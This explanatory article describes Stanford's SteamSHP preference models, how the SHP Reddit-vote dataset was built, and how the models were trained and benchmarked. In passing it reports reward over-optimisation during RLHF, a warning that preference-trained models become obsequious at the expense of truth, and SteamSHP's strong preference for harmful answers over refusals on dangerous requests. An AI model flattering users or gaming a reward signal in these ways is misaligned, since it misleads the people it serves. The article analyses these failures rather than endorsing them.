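# SteamSHP: Stanford's open preference models trained on Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness data

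## Preference data before SteamSHP and how the Stanford dataset was built

SteamSHP is a pair of open language models that predict which of two answers to a question people will find more helpful. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky released them in February 2023 through the Stanford NLP group's account on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. SteamSHP-XL has 3 billion parameters and SteamSHP-Large has 780 million. The group made both by further training Google's FLAN-T5, a general-purpose text model, on two collections of human judgments. One is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose preferences the group inferred from Reddit votes. The other is the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the documentation page for the smaller model, it can be used to evaluate text that other models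 write and to supply the reward for training them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. It relies on comparisons because, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Each data point is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that people preferred. The label is only relative, so a model can still learn something from a pair in which both responses are wrong.

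*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) treats three steps as essential. First, people compare responses. Then the developer fits a scoring model to the comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response people chose. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the scoring model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward higher-rated responses. Nobody needs to read the responses during that last step, so training also rewards responses that the scoring model wrongly rates highly. Bai and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate scoring model to each half. They trained language models using one scoring model and checked the results with the other. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000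 training samples. After that, the scoring model used for training gave clearly higher scores than the independent one.

A reward model reads a prompt with a single response and returns a number. A preference model reads the prompt with two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can compare the two directly, but it doesn't produce the single-response scores that reinforcement learning needs. It is also slow for ranking, because ten responses make 45 pairs, while a reward model needs only ten scores. SteamSHP was trained as a preference model, though its makers also describe a way to get single-response scores from it. The literature uses these terms loosely. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) uses "preference model" for a network that gives one number to one text, which is a reward model as defined here, and Bai and colleagues do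 the same.

A reward model's scores turn into predictions about pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that people prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters. A reward model's score for one response therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for another.

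Training works backward from people's choices to the scores. The loss that Askell and colleagues use for each pair is log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Adjusting the model to lower the average loss raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Bai and colleagues found that models they trained on helpfulness comparisons alone were very well calibrated, so when the scores implied a 73% chance, people agreed with the model about that often.

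### What was public by early 2023

Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and notes that even in 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. A university group in early 2023 had few sources of such data. The options were a public set of ranked summaries and HH-RLHF.

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF through a chat window. Crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, and at each turn the window showed two replies, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Bai and colleagues report 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from their first model, 52,000 from a setup that showed only the best of several sampled replies, and 22,000 from models that had already been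 through RLHF. SteamSHP's training data excludes a separate harmlessness part, in which workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

Each HH-RLHF label is one person's opinion of two machine-written replies, and the opinions are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links.

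Reddit offered a cheaper source, and Anthropic had already tried it. Askell and colleagues built 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit by taking two comment threads under the same post and labelling the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They don't mention any condition on when the comments were posted. They mixed these pairs with others from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, trained models on the mixture, and then trained them on sets of other judgments. The first stage clearly helped when those sets were small. However, the models did better when the first stage taught only a crude good/bad distinction than when it taught the full ranking. The researchers suspected that a ranking learned from web data often has to be unlearned later, which is a reason for some caution about how well Reddit votes predict other people's preferences. Anthropic did not release the Reddit pairs.

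Stanford also needed a model to train, and it chose FLAN-T5, a version of Google's earlier T5 model that had been trained on more than 1,000 additional tasks and was much better at following instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 large*, there is one FLAN-T5 for each size of T5, and the licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. Stanford fine-tuned FLAN-T5 and published the result under the same licence.

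### How SHP infers a preference from votes

Each preference pair in SHP consists of two comments on the same Reddit post, with the higher-scoring comment treated as preferred. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. SHP keeps a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. A comment posted ten minutes after the question can be seen by nearly all of the post's readers, while one posted the next day may be seen by very few. If the earlier comment scores higher, the reason could be its quality or its head start. If the later comment scores higher, it does so despite the other's head start.

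In an invented example, a post asks how to keep basil fresh. At 09:00 someone suggests wrapping it in damp paper and putting it in the fridge. At 11:30 someone else recommends a glass of water on the counter, because cold blackens the leaves. When the researchers collect the post, the 09:00 comment has a score of 12 and the 11:30 comment has 30. Because the later comment has the higher score, the pair goes into the dataset with the glass of water as the preferred answer. The entry records a time difference of 9,000 seconds and a score ratio of 2.5 (30 divided by 12). If the scores were swapped, the pair would be left out rather than included with the opposite label, since the 09:00 comment might lead only because readers had two and a half more hours to see it.

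Stanford's dataset card, the documentation page for SHP, is inconsistent about which comment came first. The introduction gives the rule that the preferred comment was written later and scored higher, along with the reason for it. In the list under "Data Selection", however, the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other. The list is almost certainly wrong, because the data field for the time difference counts how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative. The card for SHP-2, the successor dataset, repeats the list's condition, but its sample entry follows the introduction's rule. The preferred answer there has a score of 5 and was posted 23,048 seconds after an answer with a score of 2.

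A side effect of the rule is that the preferred comment in every pair is the later one, unless both were posted at the same time. Later comments may differ systematically from earlier ones, perhaps because their writers took longer or had read the earlier answers. If so, that difference correlates with the label, and a model trained on SHP can learn to score it as helpfulness.

### Filters, subreddits and sizes

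Reddit makes it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts from a subreddit (a topic forum). Stanford started with those 1,000 and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, collecting up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. It kept only text posts, not links, from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and excluded posts that had been edited or marked over-18. Comments needed a score of at least 2 and could not be from moderators, deleted users or the post's author.

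The group also took at most 50 comments per post. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of comments, so 50 comments make 1,225 pairs and 200 would make 19,900. Without a cap, a few popular threads could have made up most of the data.

None of these filters is based on a comment's content. In the card's sample entry, someone with about ten pounds of raspberries asks how to break them down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other is about how fast raspberry stains fade from a dress.

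Quality control came mostly from the choice of subreddits. Each needed at least 100,000 subscribers, posts containing questions or instructions, users who valued answers for being helpful, and topics that were at least somewhat objective, which is why askscience qualified and AskAmericans did not. Eighteen subreddits qualified, and their sizes varied widely.

| Subreddit | Pairs | Subreddit | Pairs |
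|---|---|---|---|
| askengineers | 62,888 | askphilosophy | 11,592 |
| askculinary | 50,367 | askhr | 9,331 |
| askbaking | 47,647 | askphysics | 8,360 |
| changemyview | 41,646 | askdocs | 7,219 |
| askacademia | 35,253 | askanthropology | 4,381 |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | askvet | 3,694 |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | askhistorians | 3,541 |
| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | askcarguys | 3,503 |
| askscience | 15,192 | asksocialscience | 3,041 |

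The dataset contains 385,563 preference pairs. Cooking and baking subreddits supply a quarter of them, and the five largest subreddits supply more than 60%. SteamSHP was trained on only a subset, chosen mainly for large score ratios.

Stanford split the data by post into training, validation and test sets of 90%, 5% and 5%. Splitting by post keeps all the pairs from a thread in the same set. This matters because one comment can appear in many pairs, and a model tested on threads it had trained on could score well by memorizing which comments had won. Posts yield different numbers of pairs, so the split is somewhat uneven when counted in pairs. The test set has 18,409 pairs overall but only 117 from askcarguys, so an accuracy of 70% there would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

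### SHP beside HH-RLHF and ELI5

SHP consists of single questions with answers written by people, and each label combines the votes of a varying number of Reddit users. HH-RLHF contains conversations of several turns with responses written by models, and each label records one crowdworker's choice. Stanford presents the two datasets as complementary, which is a fair argument for training on both. Only the Anthropic data contains text by language models, which is mostly what SteamSHP would have to judge.

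ELI5, like SHP, comes from Reddit. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, collected 272,000 questions from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five to teach models to write paragraph-length answers. They kept questions that had a score of at least 2 and at least one answer with such a score, and took the top-voted answer as the reference. Earlier answers have more time to collect votes, which does little harm when a model only needs a decent answer to imitate, but does harm when the task is to say which of two answers is better. Stanford objects to ELI5 as preference data because it includes comments and scores but lacks the timestamps needed to correct for exposure. Stanford's card also lists three domains for ELI5, although Fan and colleagues used one subreddit. The figure matches the version on Hugging Face, which adds askscience and AskHistorians, as the example in *Reusable Templates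 and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes. All three subreddits are among SHP's eighteen.

### What the votes measure

Timestamps correct for only one distortion in the votes. Reddit also displays scores while people vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford acknowledges this and cites *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013), which describes an experiment on a news site that works much like Reddit. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A false positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. False negative ratings had no matching effect, because users corrected them.

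That 25% can be roughly compared with the score ratios in SHP. If a later comment has a score of 25 and an earlier one has 20, the ratio is 1.25, and one lucky early vote could account for the whole gap. A ratio of 2 or more is harder to explain that way, though 25% is an average and some comments must have gained much more. The later-and-higher rule doesn't correct for this, since a late comment can get a lucky vote as easily as an early one. Stanford concludes only that models trained on SHP may not generalize to settings where people vote independently, without seeing a running score. Crowdworkers who compare two replies in private judge them in this way.

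The votes come from Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Adding HH-RLHF does little to broaden the sample, since Anthropic recruited its main pool of crowdworkers in the United States.

The most serious limit is probably that voters reward answers that seem useful to them, whether or not they are true. Most comments cite no sources. Stanford names askhistorians, where moderators expect sources, as an exception, but it makes up less than 1% of the pairs. A confident wrong answer in legaladvice or askdocs can win, and the dataset then records it as the better one. The labels also do not measure harm. Stanford advises against using SHP to reduce harmful output, because the data lacks the toxic examples a model would need to learn from.

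The group later extended the method to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The resulting dataset, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas across Reddit and Stack Exchange. The commit history of Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* shows the full upload on 14 July 2023, five months after SteamSHP, so SHP-2 was not used to train the models. Stack Exchange has stricter moderation, and the group loosened its filters there. For example, it accepted negative scores because it considered them more likely to indicate a misinformed answer than a toxic one.

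### The paper that users cite

The dataset and model cards list *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) as the paper to cite. It appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2022 and is older than both SHP and SteamSHP. It covers how to measure the difficulty of a dataset for a given kind of model.

The authors start from a puzzle about encryption. Suppose a model can learn to tell whether a sentence is positive or negative. Encrypt the sentences and the task becomes far harder, yet Shannon's measure of information does not change, because it assumes unlimited computing power and so includes any effort needed to break the code. V-usable information, a quantity from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, counts only what a particular family of models V can extract. Write X for the input, Y for the label, and f[X](Y) for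 the probability that a model f gives to the correct label after reading the input. With ∅ for an empty input, the definitions are

$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)], \qquad H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[X](Y)]$$

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)$$

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the best model in the family is given no input, and H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains when the best model is given the input. The V-usable information is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y|X), measured in bits. Estimating it takes two training runs, one with the inputs and one with blanks in their place.

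In SHP, for example, the labels are split about evenly between A and B, so the uncertainty without input is about 1 bit. Suppose a model from the family picks the preferred comment 80% of the time and always gives its pick a probability of 0.8. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.72 bits, so the comments hold about 0.28 bits of usable information for models of that kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single examples, which is the log-probability of the correct label with the input minus its log-probability without the input. A negative value means the model would have done better without the input. In other datasets, some of the examples with the lowest values were mislabeled.

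Such a tool might help someone sift noisy Reddit votes. Stanford's only explanation of the connection is that SHP "was created using the techniques proposed in the following paper". The cards don't specify which techniques the group used or at what stage. The SHP-2 card gives the citation as a placeholder until a paper about the data itself comes out.

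## How SteamSHP was trained, prompted and tested in February 2023

Stanford put the dataset's files online on 19 February 2023, according to the commit history of Stanford NLP's *SHP* (2023). SteamSHP-XL followed on 20 February (Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, 2023) and SteamSHP-Large on 21 February (Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large*, 2023). Ethayarajh and Zhang trained the models, while Wang and Jurafsky advised on how to build the dataset. The group wrote in an early copy of the larger model's card, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, that a paper would be out soon. A later copy no longer has that sentence, and the paper never appeared.

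FLAN-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, so one half of the network processes the whole input and the other half generates the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Transformer models* (2023) lists five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Stanford used the 780-million and 3-billion versions and did not release a SteamSHP based on the largest.

SteamSHP is an ordinary text model that has learned to complete a fixed template with the letter A or B. The usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, instead computes a single number from the network's internal representation of a response.

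### Choosing 125,000 of 392,000 examples

Stanford had 392,000 preference pairs available for training and used 125,000. Of the 392,000, 348,718 came from SHP's training split, which leaves about 43,000 from HH-RLHF. That is close to the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's first model, so the HH-RLHF portion probably included only that batch.

Some pairs were too long to use. The question and both answers have to fit in one input, and SHP's longest entries run to about 10,100 tokens. When the group trained on inputs of more than 512 tokens, the loss did not converge, meaning that the model's error never settled at a low value. The group set a limit of 500 tokens, which left a little room for later changes to the wording of the form. It shortened questions as far as possible to get under the limit, but some pairs still did not fit. Stanford advises anyone training a similar model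 to skip such pairs instead of cutting the answers.

This limit is tight because 500 tokens hold about 375 English words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token. Two 190-word answers would leave no room for the question.

The group also chose to keep only SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and at most five pairs from any one post. The ratio is a crude guide to how clear a preference is. Comments with scores of 4 and 2 qualify though only two votes separate them, while comments with scores of 300 and 200 do not, despite a difference of a hundred votes. Still, the cutoff removes many pairs in which a few early votes could have decided the winner.

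The limit of five pairs per post is meant to prevent overfitting, since a model trained on dozens of pairs with the same winning comment can memorize that comment.

Stanford applied neither restriction to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has no vote counts to filter by. If nearly all of the HH-RLHF pairs fit within the length limit, they made up about a third of the training data, compared with a ninth of the available data. The selection therefore gave much more weight to the HH-RLHF pairs, the only ones with answers written by language models.

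### The askculinary experiment

The published evidence for selecting training pairs this way comes from one cooking subreddit, askculinary. Stanford fine-tuned one FLAN-T5-xl model on that subreddit's pairs and another on only the pairs that met both restrictions, then plotted their accuracy against the score ratio of the test pairs. The model trained on less data was more accurate on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, and the group saw no real downside at higher ratios.

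Removing pairs with close scores from the training data made the model more accurate on such pairs, probably because their labels are so noisy that they do more harm than good. However, the experiment changed both the score-ratio cut-off and the limit per post, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether the same cut-off suits subreddits with far fewer votes per comment.

On the dataset card, Stanford also recommends training for only a few epochs, or passes through the training data, again because the same comment appears in many pairs. It cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which suggests a single epoch for reward models. The model cards don't give SteamSHP's learning rate or number of epochs.

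Stanford also advises testing a model on the kind of question it trained on. It warns that a model fine-tuned on askculinary will do poorly on askcarguys, a forum about cars, though it gives no figures. A model that does poorly on an unrelated forum may do no better on summaries, code or stories. SteamSHP's wider training set should help, but it contains only questions from 18 Reddit forums and conversations with Anthropic's crowdworkers.

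### The input form and the one-letter answer

SteamSHP expects its input in this form:

```
POST: the question, or the conversation so far

RESPONSE A: one answer

RESPONSE B: the other answer

Which response is better? RESPONSE
```

The post and the answers can't contain line breaks, because line breaks separate the parts of the prompt. The prompt ends with the word "RESPONSE", so the natural next token is a letter. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the user takes the most likely one. In SHP, Stanford randomized which comment appears as A, so an answer's position doesn't help predict the label. The cards don't report how often swapping the two answers changes a SteamSHP model's prediction.

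If an input is too long, Stanford NLP recommends splitting it into sentences and keeping only those that fit, again cutting from the post before cutting from the answers. Evaluating long answers therefore means either cutting them or exceeding the lengths the model was trained on.

Both cards use the same example. Someone ordered 5 pounds of limes from the delivery service Instacart, received 50, and wants to know what to do with them. Response A suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. Response B is "Lime marmalade lol". SteamSHP-Large outputs B and SteamSHP-XL outputs A.

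Stanford doesn't comment on the disagreement or report which answer Reddit preferred. Most people would probably find the advice about freezing more useful, but a joke can do well on Reddit. A single pair is weak evidence of which model is better, but it does show that two models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on a simple case. The cards don't include a figure for how often that happens.

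### Scoring a single response

To score a single response, Stanford puts it in position A and a null response consisting of a full stop in position B. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the letter A. For the advice about freezing lime juice, SteamSHP-Large gives 0.8617 and SteamSHP-XL gives 0.819.

The scores are almost always between 0.8 and 1.0, since nearly any answer is more helpful than a full stop, so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean that a response is good. Scores also aren't comparable between the two models. XL gives the freezing advice a lower score than Large does, even though only XL ranks that advice above the marmalade.

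Differences between scores are also hard to read directly. Stanford's example is a response with 0.95 and another with 0.80 for the same question, where the one with 0.95 should win. It doesn't work out by how much. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an answer if we treat each score as the probability of beating the full stop. Call the underlying scores r₁ and r₂, and the full stop's r₀. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are then

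$$r_1 - r_0 = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.944, \qquad r_2 - r_0 = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.386$$

The full stop drops out when we subtract one from the other:

$$r_1 - r_2 \approx 1.558, \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.558}} \approx 0.83$$

So people should prefer the response with 0.95 to the one with 0.80 about 83% of the time. Putting the raw probabilities into the formula instead would give a difference of 0.15 and a preference of only 54%. The distortion is worst near the top of the range, where scores of 0.999 and 0.990 differ by only 0.009 but imply a preference of 91%.

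Stanford suggests normalizing the probabilities but also allows users to use the logit instead, which is the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability. Calculating the log-odds requires the logit for B as well as the logit for A.

All of this assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, which SteamSHP's design doesn't guarantee. A reward model scores each response separately, so its preferences always form a consistent ranking. SteamSHP reads both responses together, so its prediction can depend on how they relate, such as whether one corrects a mistake in the other. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. The lime example could be used to test the assumption. SteamSHP-Large prefers the marmalade in a direct comparison, so if Bradley-Terry held exactly, the marmalade would have to score more than 0.8617 against a full stop, but the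 card doesn't include that score.

Stanford did measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses. It scored the two responses in each test pair separately, predicted that people preferred the higher-scoring one, and compared this with asking the model directly which response was better. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points for Large and 0.6 for XL, or roughly 100 of the 18,621 pairs tested. The drop is surprisingly small, since SHP probably contains few comments as empty as a full stop. The shortcut seems to work well for ranking several answers to one question.

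Reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their ranking, and accuracy tests only the ranking. It also pushes the language model toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the training data. The cards don't report any attempt to train a language model with SteamSHP's scores.

### Accuracy by domain

Stanford tested both models on the SHP and HH-RLHF test sets, leaving out pairs it could not shorten to 500 tokens. That left 18,621 of 20,753 pairs. SteamSHP-XL predicted the preferred response in 72.8% of them and SteamSHP-Large in 72.0%. Guessing would give 50%. XL has almost four times as many parameters as Large and got about 140 more pairs right.

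The table below gives the percent accuracy in each domain. The last column shows the size of each test set before Stanford removed the long pairs. The figure for the Anthropic data is the total minus SHP's test pairs.

| Domain | XL | Large | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| legaladvice | 80.68 | 79.58 | 1,011 |
| askphysics | 80.00 | 78.88 | 587 |
| askhr | 77.43 | 75.07 | 395 |
| askvet | 77.42 | 76.96 | 224 |
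| askanthropology | 75.94 | 79.25 | 268 |
| askcarguys | 75.68 | 72.97 | 117 |
| askhistorians | 74.76 | 74.76 | 164 |
| askacademia | 74.42 | 74.42 | 1,708 |
| explainlikeimfive | 73.92 | 73.12 | 1,070 |
| Anthropic (helpfulness) | 73.10 | 73.10 | 2,344 |
| asksocialscience | 73.08 | 82.31 | 188 |
| asksciencefiction | 72.83 | 72.66 | 1,987 |
| askdocs | 72.10 | 69.20 | 455 |
| askculinary | 71.99 | 71.99 | 2,563 |
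| askengineers | 71.83 | 71.46 | 2,638 |
| askscience | 71.14 | 69.26 | 977 |
| changemyview | 70.43 | 69.84 | 1,836 |
| askphilosophy | 69.07 | 68.37 | 677 |
| askbaking | 67.41 | 66.56 | 1,544 |
| All | 72.78 | 72.03 | 20,753 |

Stanford labels the overall figure "unweighted", but it almost certainly pools all the test pairs, so askengineers counts for far more than askcarguys. Weighting XL's domain results by the number of test pairs gives 72.8%. The overall figure isn't the plain average of the 19 domains, which would be 73.9% for XL and 73.7% for Large.

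The largest gap between the models is in asksocialscience, where Large, the smaller model, is ahead by nine points. The only number of tested pairs that fits both percentages is 130, of which XL got 95 right and Large 107. With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of almost four points, and one gap of this size among 19 domains is not surprising. In askcarguys, XL's lead of 2.7 points comes from at most three pairs.

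Both models have identical results in four domains. In askhistorians, which has a small test set, this could easily be a coincidence. That is less plausible in askculinary, askacademia and the Anthropic data, because both models would have had to get exactly the same number of pairs right in all three, out of well over a thousand each time. The totals also suggest a mistake. Stanford reports an overall gap of 0.75 points between the models, but the domain results, weighted by size, give a gap of only about 0.4. Probably someone wrote the Large card by editing the XL card from the day before and left four of the old figures in place. If so, Large's true accuracy on the Anthropic data is unknown, and likely a little below 73.1%. That figure matters more than the other three because only the Anthropic test set contains answers written by models.

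Domains with more training data did not always have higher accuracy. SHP has 44,007 training pairs from askbaking, the domain with the worst results, but only 7,364 from askphysics, where XL reached 80%. Good and bad physics answers may be easier to tell apart than two workable baking tips, though the cards contain no explanation.

### What 72.8% means

Nobody should expect a model to reach 100% accuracy on these tests. Stanford trained only on SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, but it also tested on pairs with closer scores, and some of their labels are nearly random. Stanford therefore recommends reporting accuracy as a curve against the score ratio. The model cards give only one number per domain, so readers can't tell whether SteamSHP fails mainly on pairs with close scores or also on pairs with a clear difference.

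On Anthropic's helpfulness data, SteamSHP-XL agreed with the crowdworkers 73.1% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time. The two figures may not come from the same comparisons. Even if they do, they don't show that the model judges helpfulness better than the researchers, because a model trained on the crowdworkers' choices can learn their habits, such as preferring replies that merely look well sourced.

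The cards also lack a baseline, such as the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 22.8 points above chance depends on what the answers mean. The test questions come from the same forums and crowdworkers as the training data, so the results don't show how accurate SteamSHP is on other kinds of text. They also give no estimate for the tenth of the test pairs that were too long.

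### Stated limits of use

Stanford warns against using SteamSHP for detecting toxic text, making ethical judgments or similar tasks, because it trained the models to predict which response people find more helpful, not which is less harmful. The difference is greatest for dangerous requests, where detailed instructions may well help the person asking more than a refusal would, and little in the training data would teach the model to score the refusal higher. For judging harm, Stanford points developers to the part of HH-RLHF that it left out of training.

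The models can also pass on biases and misinformation from the votes. Stanford NLP also cites a warning from Anthropic's earlier work that models optimized for human preference can become obsequious at the expense of the truth. If people prefer to hear that they are right, a developer who uses SteamSHP as a reward model could end up with an obsequious model even when the scores are accurate.

Stanford mentions poor performance on unfamiliar topics only in the advice on the dataset card, not in the limitations on the model cards. On the same dataset card, it encourages people to use SteamSHP for evaluation, reward models or "another purpose you deem fit".

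## How SteamSHP compared with other reward models, from Llama 2 to RewardBench

Within about a year of SteamSHP's release, two other groups tested it on material beyond Stanford's test sets, including replies from much newer chatbots.

### Meta's comparison in July 2023

While building Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It compared them with SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant, and GPT-4, which it asked to choose the better of two answers. Some of the test pairs came from Meta's annotators, who wrote prompts and chose between replies from two variants of Llama 2-Chat. Meta held back 1,000 of these comparisons from each batch for testing. The other test sets came from public datasets. The table gives percent accuracy.

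| Test set | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | GPT-4 | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 52.8 | 53.8 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta, safety | 43.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.8 | 67.7 | – | 72.0 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 34.2 | 68.4 | – | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 54.7 | 71.7 | – | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| SHP | 75.7 | 55.0 | – | 80.0 | 65.2 |

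The first row matters most for anyone who wanted to train a chatbot with SteamSHP in 2023, and XL did barely better than guessing on it. The task was hard for every model because both replies came from similar systems. Meta's helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time when annotators had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Even so, XL beat chance by only about a fifth as much as Meta's model did.

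SteamSHP-XL scored 21 points higher than the Open Assistant model on SHP but lower on every other test set, despite being about seven times as large. Meta's helpfulness model scored higher than XL even on SHP, though Meta's training data included about 75,000 SHP pairs. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, XL picked the more harmful reply about two-thirds of the time.

### How RewardBench works

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), was the first broad public benchmark for reward models. They thought the older test sets were inadequate because annotators disagree so often that accuracy tends to stop at 60% to 70%, and several newer preference datasets had no test set at all. For most of RewardBench, they instead looked for pairs where someone could check the reason for preferring one answer, such as a bug or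 a wrong fact in the other. A model gets a pair right if it ranks the better answer above the worse one.

| Section | Pairs | What the model compares | XL | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good and clearly weaker chatbot answers | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Closer pairs and trick questions | 36.8 | 33.1 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and answers, to both dangerous and harmless requests | 29.0 | 28.1 |
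| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty math or code | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | Pairs from four older preference datasets | 65.0 | 62.7 |

Math and code each make up half of the Reasoning score, and the four datasets in Prior Sets count equally despite their very different sizes. In the total, Prior Sets has half the weight of the other sections, because the group considered the older data noisy and its tasks poorly defined. XL's total is therefore

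$$\frac{85.5 + 36.8 + 29.0 + 38.4 + 0.5 \times 65.0}{4.5} \approx 49.4$$

Large scored 47.6. In the paper's full ranking of more than 80 models, XL is fourth from the bottom and Large second from the bottom, both below random guessing. The top model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0.

The published Safety scores appear to contain a mistake. The section includes 404 requests from the XSTest dataset: 250 harmless ones, for which a reward model should score an answer above a refusal, and 154 dangerous ones, for which it should score the refusal higher. Weighting XL's results by these numbers gives a Safety score of 37.8, not the published 29.0. Swapping the two numbers exactly reproduces the published scores for XL, Large and ArmoRM. With the correct weights, XL's total would be 51.3 and Large's 49.6. Both would still rank near the bottom, since several of the models around them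 would gain too.

So XL's place just below random guessing means little. Small differences in the total are unreliable. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user whose results from the RewardBench software changed with the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. XL's total also averages very different results, from 98.9% on one set of chat answers to 3% on two sets of refusals.

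### Strong and weak chatbots

SteamSHP-XL did well when one answer came from a much better chatbot than the other. It was right on 93.0% of pairs comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, and on 98.9% of pairs comparing Tülu 2 70B with OpenAI's older Davinci003.

The exception is a subset in which the two chatbots write answers of about the same length, where XL's accuracy fell to 69.5%. The better answers come from Llama 2 Chat 70B and average 1,790 characters, and the worse ones come from Guanaco 13B and average 1,774. The two chatbots have win rates of 93% and 53% on a separate leaderboard, so the gap in quality is almost as large as between Tülu 2 and Davinci003 (95% and 50%).

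Length probably explains much of that drop, since Davinci003 tends to write short answers. The equal-length subset is somewhat harder for many models, but GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 96.8% to 88.4%, and ArmoRM did slightly better on it than on the Davinci003 pairs. XL still scored well above chance on the equal-length answers, so it had learned something besides a preference for longer text.

Lambert and colleagues also tested the models on human judgments of chatbot answers from another benchmark, MT-Bench. They left these results out of the total because some models might have been trained on the data. XL agreed with the human judges 64.9% of the time, and a GPT-4 model 72.0%. XL did much better here than on Meta's pairs, where it scored 52.8%, probably because MT-Bench covers chatbots of very different strength, while Meta compared variants of a single model.

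### Consistently wrong answers

A model that can't tell two answers apart should get about half right, and on 100 pairs its score would fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. XL got 3 of 100 right on dangerous requests and 3 of 100 on offensive ones. It could clearly tell the refusals from the harmful answers, but it preferred the harmful answers 97% of the time in both subsets.

In the XSTest pairs, the request made little difference to whether XL preferred an answer or a refusal. It preferred the answer for 88.0% of the requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and for 79.9% of those that really were dangerous. The second figure should have been close to zero, as it was for ArmoRM.

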